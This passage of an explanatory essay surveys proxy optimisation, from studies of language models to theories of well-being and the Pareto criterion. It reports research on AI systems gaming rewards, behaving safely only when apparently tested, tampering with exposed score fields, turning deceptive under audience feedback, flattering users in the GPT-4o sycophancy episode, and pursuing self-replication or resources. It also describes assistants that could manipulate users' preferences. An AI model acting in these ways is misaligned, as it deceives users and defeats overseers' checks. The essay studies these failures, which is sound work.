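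In the task with two goals, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split, then gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 to the end. The totals were 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. Both models did better when the instructions recommended balance, but in one of those runs GPT-4o mini still gave everything to one goal from step 6. The faults in the potato task were milder. Claude 3.5 Haiku took somewhat too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little, and in one run kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 with the stock at its limit of 20.

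Pihlakas and Kuriakose call these failures systematic but give no overall failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank models. Some runs finished without failing. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in their LessWrong summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that a model usually does not recover once it has flipped.

The models started well, and the record of past steps was far below the limit on how much text they could take in at once, so Pihlakas and Kuriakose infer that the models understood the tasks and drifted later. They suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers. It may also fall back on treating more as better, a tendency that could come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. They also suggest that training may add up the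 rewards for different goals, so that ten units of one goal count as much as five units of each of two goals.

The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the revised paper presents its results as evidence about behaviour, not mechanisms. The steady addition of five looks at least as much like copying as maximising. The runaway model's reward also got worse the further it overshot, whereas a competent maximiser of those rewards would have kept both levels near 100. So *BioBlue* is evidence that a sound measure does not guarantee sound behaviour, which is a separate problem from measures that leave things out. Both models date from 2024, and the results do not show how the far stronger agents of 2026 would do.

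### Winning over a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a score that did not measure whether their messages were true. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one.

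El and Zou tried two ways of training on these choices. In the first, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The model had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience could not check its messages against the source. After training, one model advertised a watch case made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another example, a post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

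To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o check each message against its source for particular faults, such as misrepresenting the product. They did this for 1,024 new products, candidates or stories in each job, and averaged three passes. The paper's headline figures are gains of 6.3% in sales, 4.9% in votes and 7.5% in engagement, alongside rises of 14.0% in deceptive marketing, 22.3% in election disinformation and 188.6% in social media disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% gain means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version. The rises in harm are relative increases, mostly from low starting rates.

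| Job and harm | Model and training | Contests won | Harmful messages before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
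| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Only the pair of social media figures in the headline comes from a single trained model. The model with the 6.3% gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and the election figures come from two different models.

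The sales result is weak. A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three extra messages in 1,024, and in two of GPT-4o's three passes the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger, since false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49 and the passes agreed closely. Llama's false posts became less common with the same training, but the other nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse. El and Zou count populist rhetoric among the harms, though they accept that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

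GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones on 18 of 20 messages for four of the five harms, and on 16 of 20 for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Twenty messages are too few to reveal a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would matter when the harms are this rare. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, deceptive marketing and populism still rose by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

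In one test of persuasion, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. El and Zou did not test whether real buyers would keep rewarding false claims once they could look up the product.

A model can drift in this direction without any training. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes a GPT-4 agent that rewrites its tweets over several rounds of engagement feedback. The tweets became more engaging and more toxic, even when GPT-4 had instructions to avoid toxic tweets. In the Claude 3 family, the effect was worse in larger models. This suggests that a more capable model will not necessarily correct for what a score omits.

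### Rewards with loopholes

Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning and acting as agents. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes models more prone to instrumental convergence, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. They compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models whose rewards came from human feedback. In one test, a model tasked with making money pursued self-replication.

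The reasoning models consistently showed such behaviour more often. However, a reading group pointed out that He and colleagues compared finished products, which differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning. The only clean comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek had said publicly that it built R1 from V3. Some of the prompts also seemed to encourage unorthodox solutions, so models that produced them may just have been following instructions. The study gives some reason to suspect that reinforcement learning increases this behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect.

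*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, comes closer to a test of cause because its authors did the training themselves. They built four training environments, each with a loophole that nobody told the models about. In these environments, a model could get a higher reward by:

- behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests
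- copying text to satisfy an automatic metric
- claiming too much confidence in its own answers
- altering a score field that the designers had left exposed.

The models often learned to use the loopholes. Ordinary measures of task performance sometimes stayed the same or even improved, so an engineer watching only those would have missed the problem. The habits carried over somewhat to other tasks, and they also passed to models that learned by imitating the first ones. In several cases, they were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement. The environments had loopholes by design, so the experiments don't show how common such flaws are in commercial training.

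Pan's dissertation includes a related test on text adventure games whose designers award points for achievements. Agents trained to maximise points behaved less morally than an agent that chose actions at random. Simple measures improved the agents' behaviour. In one game, a language model recognised which action would earn the points for killing a character, but declined to take it because its instructions were to behave ethically.

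### Clicks and stated wishes

The usual score for social networks is engagement, meaning likes, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour. Economists would call this evidence of revealed preferences, the wishes that people's actions imply, as opposed to stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

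In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the person, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The second set gives a baseline for measuring what the algorithm adds to people's own choices of whom to follow.

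The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the tweet author's political opponents, by 0.24. Researchers commonly treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The algorithm's selection also made readers feel slightly worse about the other side, by 0.17.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall (by 0.06) and its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people said they wanted overall, but a poor one for political tweets.

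Milli and colleagues then simulated a different measure by keeping, from each person's 20 or so tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds. People apparently want some of the one-sidedness that critics blame on the algorithm.

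A small change seemed to avoid this drawback. Many tweets tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and Milli and colleagues had at first broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to opponents, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more of their own side. This adds a second value to the measure, which users had not asked for and somebody has to decide to include.

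These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and none of them used the alternative feed. If a platform ranked by stated preference for years, authors would learn to write posts that people say they want, and people's answers might become a less reliable guide to what is worth reading.

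A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests why what engages people differs from what they value. In autumn 2024, it compared how 715 American users ranked 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. The correlation used is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with theirs, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

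Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less because people often reply to object. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and so are shown more of them. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it, and cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

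### A chatbot that pleased too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes such behaviour, known as sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific. Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users press after an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been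 keeping sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that tests the changes separately. If it is right, the problem resembles the wrong weights in the content recommendation example more than a missing attribute.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released it. The company's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it.

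By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should be a better proxy than a rating given seconds after a flattering answer, although people can stay satisfied for a long time with something that is bad for them.

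### What carries over from the paperclip story

In most of these cases, as with the paperclips, the score could not measure the harm. El and Zou found the false claims only by having GPT-4o compare them with the product descriptions, and Milli and colleagues had to ask people what they wanted. *BioBlue* is the exception, because its rewards did get worse as the model fell into runaway optimisation. None of the systems needed malice or a wish for power to do harm, and the models in *Moloch's Bargain* became less truthful even though they were instructed to be truthful.

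The damage was far smaller than the paperclip machine's, and different in kind. ChatGPT and Twitter affected what people read, usually only a little at a time, but they affected very large numbers of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the update. The studies also give no evidence that optimising the same scores harder would end in catastrophe. The experiments covered short training runs and existing products, which are very different from the unlimited optimisation in the theorems.

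The greatest difference from Bostrom's machine is that people could still change the measure. OpenAI had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o, and the newer one did nothing to stop the company from restoring it. Some effects are harder to undo, such as the habits of exploiting loopholes that persisted through further training or passed to other models. On social media, the main obstacle to changing the measure is commercial. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to keep a measure that its users would not choose. A platform may lose little by changing it, however. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

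## Choosing what counts as good for one person

Ranking by engagement gave Twitter users an angrier feed than ranking by what they said they wanted, but neither measure settles which feed was better for them. That depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call welfare or well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists say welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists say it is having a set of goods such as knowledge and friendship. In ordinary life the theories mostly agree, since people want friends and enjoy having them. But an optimiser may search far outside ordinary life, so its designer needs to know what would happen if a machine maximised welfare exactly as each theory defines it.

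### Pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. The easiest way for an optimiser to score well on this measure may be to stimulate the parts of a person's brain that produce pleasure while the person lies in bed doing nothing. A designer who found this too bleak could require the pleasant experiences to have some content, such as writing a great novel, but the optimiser could simulate those experiences.

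In *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a machine that gives you whatever experiences you like for the rest of your life, without your knowing that you are inside it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way. Someone might also refuse out of duty to other people, a reason unrelated to their own welfare. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) therefore asks readers to imagine being the last person alive, with no duties to anyone, and reports that most people dislike the idea of leaving the real world.

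Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A "transformation machine" would first turn you into the sort of person you would like to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the real world any result you would have produced. He thought that surely nobody would use the transformation machine and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and character. Adding machines in this way is like repairing a proxy by adding missing attributes one at a time, since each addition fixes the last problem found but there may always be another.

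Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they don't aim at it. A reader who keeps checking how much she is enjoying a novel cannot get lost in it. Believing that real achievement matters for its own sake may therefore make life more pleasant, even if the belief is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the hedonist's strongest reply and criticises dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine. A sceptic quoted on *experience machine*, a web page of quotations, doubts that everyone would refuse to plug in, arguing that many people want happiness and don't care whether they deserve it. The thought experiment therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but it gives a designer reason to fear that an optimiser measuring only pleasure could force on everybody a life that many would refuse.

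Very weak pleasures cause a different problem. Kraut (2024) discusses "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. Suppose the best human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, and the oyster gets one unit a year. If only the total counts, the oyster has the better life once it has lived for more than 80,000 years. The philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such conclusions by ranking some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, above any amount of lower ones. But if those pleasures are better because they are nobler, pleasantness is not the only thing that counts.

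An optimiser might not need to wait 80,000 years. If a tiny artificial mind felt a thousandth of a person's pleasure using a millionth of the energy, replacing people with such minds would produce a thousand times as much pleasure with the same total energy. This assumes that the measure adds up pleasure across minds, including minds that don't exist yet, and a designer could choose a measure that doesn't.

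### Satisfied preferences

Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. Economists also had a practical reason to prefer these theories. Pleasure is hard to measure, but economists could observe a person's choices and use them to work out a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to whatever the person prefers.

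The simplest rule is that a life is better the more satisfied desires it contains. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for more of it every morning. Going without the drug is painful, but it is free and never runs out. An addict would have 365 strong desires satisfied every year, so an optimiser that counted satisfied desires would have reason to get everyone addicted. One fix is to give priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, which for most people include not being an addict.

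That doesn't help a young monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and can now choose to become a cook or a gardener outside. He chooses to stay, but has no idea what the other lives are like. Some theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Even these can seem strange. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. People disagree about whether this would be the best life for her.

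An optimiser could also misuse informed desires by forcing the monk to become a gardener on the grounds that he would want to if he knew more. This satisfies no desire he actually has. The encyclopedia points out that a theory that counts this as a benefit is really an objective list theory that uses imaginary desires to find out what is good. A designer who wants to respect the monk's preferences would have the optimiser tell him about gardening and let him choose.

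Information may not correct preferences that deprivation has shaped. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's observation that people adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman who never had a chance to go to school may know that other people go and still not want to go herself. A measure of satisfied preferences would then not count her lack of schooling as a loss.

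### When the optimiser changes what people want

An optimiser could bring about such adaptation on purpose. Suppose it maximises the share of a person's wants that are satisfied, and she has six of the ten things she wants. It can reach 100% by providing the other four or by persuading her to stop wanting them, and persuasion may be much easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same incentive in an AI assistant whose total reward is the sum of its rewards for each request. The assistant can raise that total by manipulating the user into making requests that are easier to satisfy.

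Judging every outcome by the person's original preferences would remove the benefit of manipulation. But if a student arrives at university wanting to be a lawyer and leaves wanting to be a biologist, the optimiser would still steer her towards law. Judging by her later preferences rewards manipulation, and averaging over her past, present and future selves requires a weight for each. A designer would want to accept changes that come from learning and reflection and reject those that come from pressure or deceit, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to distinguish the two.

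A different proposed solution is adapted from Thornley's work on machines that don't resist shutdown. The assistant would rank two outcomes only if the user made the same requests at the same times in both, and would otherwise treat them as incomparable. It would still try to do each task well, but it would have no reason to want the user to make one request rather than another. It remains unclear how to build this at scale.

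### Lists of goods and capabilities

With an objective list, an optimiser gains nothing by lowering people's expectations. If knowledge and friendship are on the list, a person without them is missing something, however content she feels. The usual objection is that such a list is elitist, because it counts things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory in which a good counts only if the person also enjoys or wants it, but this again gives the optimiser a reason to change what people want.

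Another answer is to put autonomy on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it on them. That is true, but an optimiser whose objective is the list will impose those goods on people unless autonomy has enough weight in the list or something else restrains the optimiser.

Sen and Nussbaum prefer to count capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. A fasting person may eat as little as a starving one, but only the fasting person could eat more. Counting capabilities leaves people free to decline a good, but it gives an optimiser full credit for opportunities that nobody takes. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, whereas Sen preferred to let public discussion decide which capabilities count.

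Aristotle thought that an account of the good life should lack nothing. This matters more when an optimiser uses the account, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows how the optimiser can drive anything left out to its minimum. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that people are unaware of most of their values and so cannot write them all down. He also doubts that anyone could weigh them exactly. Even with only 24 criteria for buying a product, nobody can state precisely how elegant the product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times.

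Inexact weights may be tolerable, since moderately wrong ones do little harm in the content recommendation example. This suggests that omissions are the greater danger. Heylighen also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought of goals as keeping many variables within desirable limits rather than maximising one number. A list of such variables needs an acceptable level for each instead of exchange rates between them, but somebody still has to set the levels and decide which take priority when they cannot all be met.

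### Income, health and life satisfaction

Governments and charities need a measure even though philosophers haven't agreed on one, and three are in common use. Income is closest to desire theories, because people can spend it on whatever they want. It leaves out unpaid goods, such as health, friendship and free time. If two neighbours stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it, both their incomes rise, even if the children get the same care.

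A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, which is 1 for full health and 0 for death. The weights often come from surveys that ask the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. If people think ten years with a bad knee are as good as eight healthy years, the weight for a bad knee is 0.8. QALYs measure only health, so an optimiser using them would forbid mountaineering because it would count the injuries and deaths but not the climbers' enjoyment.

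A wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is a one-point increase in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. People rate their own lives, so their answers can reflect anything they care about, including work and family. But the score misses deprivations they have got used to and deceptions they have never discovered, and an optimiser could raise it by persuading people to give higher answers. Valuing extra years of life in WELLBYs also requires choosing the point on the scale where a life is neither good nor bad. If that point is 0, an extra year at 4 is worth four WELLBYs, but if it is 2, the year is worth two.

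Suppose a clinic can pay for a knee operation for one patient or therapy for another patient's depression. The treatments cost the same and their effects last ten years. These invented figures show how the choice could depend on the measure:

| Treatment | Health weight | QALYs gained | Life satisfaction | WELLBYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee operation | 0.60 to 0.80 | 2 | 6.5 to 6.8 | 3 |
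| Therapy for depression | 0.75 to 0.85 | 1 | 4.5 to 6.0 | 15 |

The operation produces twice as many QALYs as the therapy, but the therapy produces five times as many WELLBYs. A difference like this could arise because healthy people who imagine a bad knee think mainly about what they would lose, while patients get used to the knee and think about other things. If so, QALYs overstate how much the knee spoils daily life. But the patient may instead have lowered her expectations, as with the woman who never went to school, in which case WELLBYs miss a real loss. If both patients are retired, their income might not change with either treatment.

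### When a means counts as an end

Money is a means to other things, and treating a means as an end can do far more damage than the size of the mistake suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, proves this for an agent that never leaves an intermediate state. The "common" state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state is a means and gives a reward of -1 for each step spent there, and the end gives a large reward, say 100.

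At each step, the agent can stay or move. If it tries to move on from the common state, it succeeds with a small probability, say one in a hundred. From the means, it can move straight to the end, which always sends it back to the common state. An agent that always moves on therefore spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It gains 100 − 1 = 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best possible result. The worst result is −1 a step, from going to the means and staying there.

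Now suppose the proxy mixes a state's reward with its value, which also includes the rewards the state can lead to later. The means has a reward of −1, but its value is high because the end is only one step away. The formulas in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* give it a value about 97 above that of the common state. If the proxy is 97% reward and 3% value, staying at the means scores about 1.9 a step, whereas always moving on scores about 1.0. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step.

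The 100 points for the end average only about one per step, so a confusion of just over 2% is enough to cause the worst possible outcome.

Such confusion is likely when a machine learns from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common way of learning rewards assumes that choices reflect only the rewards in the events compared, but people also think about what will happen afterwards. The paper proves that when people compare single steps with later events in mind, the learned reward is exactly the value. It also cites an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward had to use a ladder to get a key, but climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

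The theorem covers only the three-state example, but according to the paper, similar trouble is likely wherever the end is hard to repeat and an undesirable means is easy to repeat. Income can fit this description. Suppose a planning program manages a musician's time. For her, an ordinary week is worth 0, a week of overtime −1, and a concert tour paid for by overtime 100. The chance to start again comes about once in a hundred weeks. The program scores a week of overtime as +1 because it brings in money. It still scores a tour as 100, but it keeps her on overtime for ever because overtime scores 1 a week and touring averages 0.99.

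Income is a safer measure when people control their own time, because they can stop earning and spend the money on what they wanted it for. If a machine controls their time and is set to raise their income, nothing in that goal would lead it to let them stop earning.

### Standards for an assistant in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic either, because people construct them from values and reasons. Someone might prefer one film to another because it is funnier, or only because it is shorter. In the first case she will probably like other comedies, but in the second she may not. The preference alone doesn't show which reason she had, so it is a poor guide to choices she has not faced.

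Sometimes a person's reasons don't settle which of two options is better. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find that neither option is better, but that the two aren't equally good either. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

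Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single learned score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose standards that fit its role. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants. It helps her with hard choices by informing her, without claiming to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests, lets them develop without manipulating them, and takes other people's interests into account. They argue that companies already partly do this, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or truthful, not whether they would want those answers for themselves.

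A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Values and reasons explain what people prefer, but the assistant still has to work out which outcome the user would choose given those values and reasons, which is an informed preference. The standards also need a justification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, and people would presumably negotiate according to their preferences about how assistants should behave. If incomparable options are rare, a utility function may be a good enough approximation.

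This is a good reply to anyone who wants to do without preferences entirely, but it does not justify taking people's choices at face value. The proposed standards of conduct also tell an assistant how to help someone choose a career without ranking the careers, so an optimiser that has to rank outcomes still needs an account of what is good for that person. If a company trains the assistant on scores for good conduct, those scores are another proxy.

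### Armstrong's plan for one person's utility function

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, accepted that human preferences are incomplete and contradictory but still proposed building a utility function from them. He thought utility functions were easier to apply in new situations and more likely to stay stable if an AI modified itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI would do most of the inferring about what a person wants, while people supplied the right assumptions. The AI needs these assumptions because behaviour alone is ambiguous. A man who always loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

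Armstrong starts from "partial preferences", comparisons that a person makes in their mind while holding everything else constant. Examples are wanting to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. The AI would find these by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions, since long questioning could create new preferences. It would also correct for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI would treat happiness and respect as what he wants, and steer him away from the relationship if it wouldn't bring them.

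The AI would then extend each preference to cover all possible outcomes, weight it by how strongly the person holds it, and add up the results. Suppose a woman cares equally about success at work and being a loyal friend. One life scores 9 for success and 1 for friendship, and another scores 5 and 4. The first wins 10 to 9. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests a formula that stays close to the lowest score, so that success cannot make up for being a terrible friend. The second life wins 4 to 1 on lowest scores. He also gives weight to preferences about preferences. If the woman wishes she cared more about her friends, the AI might double the weight on friendship, and the second life would then win 13 to 11 even by addition.

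Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than the best possible one, and gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's ideas may no longer apply. He admits that a utility function taken from one short period of a life would poorly suit people who value continual moral growth. He also expects that people might reject any machine's account of their true preferences, however good.

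*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with few such parts did better than systems hand-designed in detail. It also warns that the results would often be disastrous if a machine combined a person's preferences the way that person said to.

The comments on that post discuss how an AI should extend ordinary wishes to unfamiliar cases. Today, a wish to be healthy and a wish to keep one's organs as they are lead to much the same choices. With better technology, someone who wanted to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep their organs would refuse. One commenter suggested that the AI could look for cases where plausible readings of a person's wishes disagree, and ask the person. The post's author doubted that this would be enough, because people give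 contradictory answers about situations far from their experience, and those are the cases where the AI would most need to ask.

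## Comparing outcomes with the Pareto criterion

Even a perfect utility function for each person would not determine what a machine should do when people want different things. The least controversial rule for comparing outcomes across people is the Pareto criterion, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this rule, one outcome is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

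### Three people and four outcomes

Suppose a machine has to decide what to do with an empty plot of land in a village of three people. It can leave the plot empty, lay out a park, build a library, or turn the whole village, including the people, into paperclips. The villagers rank the outcomes as follows, with 1 for the best:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 2 | 2 (tie) |
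| Library | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty plot | 3 | 3 | 2 (tie) |
| Paperclips | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) distinguishes two versions of the criterion. The weak version ranks one outcome above another only if everyone prefers it, so it puts the library above the empty plot and the paperclips below everything else. The strong version allows some people to be indifferent. Cleo doesn't care whether the plot stays empty or becomes a park, but Ana and Ben both want the park, so the strong version ranks the park higher. It also treats two outcomes as equally good if everyone is indifferent between them.

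Neither version of the criterion ranks the park against the library, because Ana prefers one and her neighbours prefer the other. The two are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, adding a bench everyone liked would make the park better than the library. But Ben would still prefer the library, so the criterion still wouldn't rank them.

A change is a Pareto improvement if the criterion ranks the new outcome above the old one. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change from it is a Pareto improvement. In the village, the park and the library are both Pareto efficient.

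### Agreement without comparing people

Welfare economists once judged a policy by adding up everyone's utility. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Economists then fell back on the Pareto criterion, as Sen (1999) describes in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* explains that the criterion survived Robbins's attack because unanimity doesn't require measuring how strongly anyone feels or comparing one person with another. The machine can rank the library above the empty plot without knowing whether Ben would enjoy it more than Ana.

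The criterion also rules out the paperclip world without needing a theory of welfare. Ana may dread the pain and Ben may dread losing everything he was working on, but both rank the paperclip world last. This depends on complete agreement. If one villager ranked the paperclip world first, or if the machine's own preference counted, that world would be Pareto efficient. Optimisers also do not satisfy the criterion automatically, because a reward model, which is a scoring function learned from human judgements, can score an outcome above one that everyone prefers.

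### How seldom everyone agrees

Suppose people rank two outcomes independently and at random, with no ties. Each of the others matches the first person's ranking with probability one half, so all *n* people agree with probability 2^(1−*n*). That is 25% for three people, 0.2% for ten and about 10^−30 for a hundred. A million random outcomes make about 500 billion pairs, and with a hundred people the chance that the criterion ranks even one of those pairs is less than one in 10^18, so practically every outcome would be efficient. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) argues that nearly all states are efficient in practice too, and that any policy an economist recommends therefore contains a political judgement.

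Real preferences are much more correlated than this because people have many of the same needs. Almost everyone wants to eat, breathe, avoid pain and keep their children alive. People also learn from each other and respond to the same events. The criterion is therefore most useful for ruling out disasters.

But even a very high correlation may not be enough for unanimity in a large population. If each person independently has a 99% chance of preferring the safer of two power stations, the probability that everyone prefers it is 37% for a hundred people and about 10^−44 for ten thousand. If one person in a million disagrees, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 objectors. A machine that could act only when the criterion was met would give each of them a veto.

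### People who cannot compare the outcomes

Some people can't say which of two outcomes is better, like the person choosing between political freedom and material security. The rule that one outcome is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative can then rank outcomes in a cycle. Suppose Ana prefers A to B but can't compare C with either. Ben prefers B to C but can't compare A with either, and Cleo prefers C to A but can't compare B with either. Ana prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, so A is better than B under the rule. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

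Hedden notes in *Parity and Pareto* that many well-known writers state the criterion in a way that has this result. They require only that the better outcome be "not worse" for everyone else, when they should require it to be at least as good. With the "at least as good" wording, the criterion doesn't rank A, B and C at all.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, think this ignores a real agreement, since nobody considers B at least as good as A. Their principle is that society shouldn't either. A can then be better than B or incomparable with it, which avoids the circle. They prove that, for choices between gambles, their principle requires society to take account of weighted sums of people's utilities, much as in a well-known theorem by John Harsanyi.

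### Efficient outcomes can be terrible

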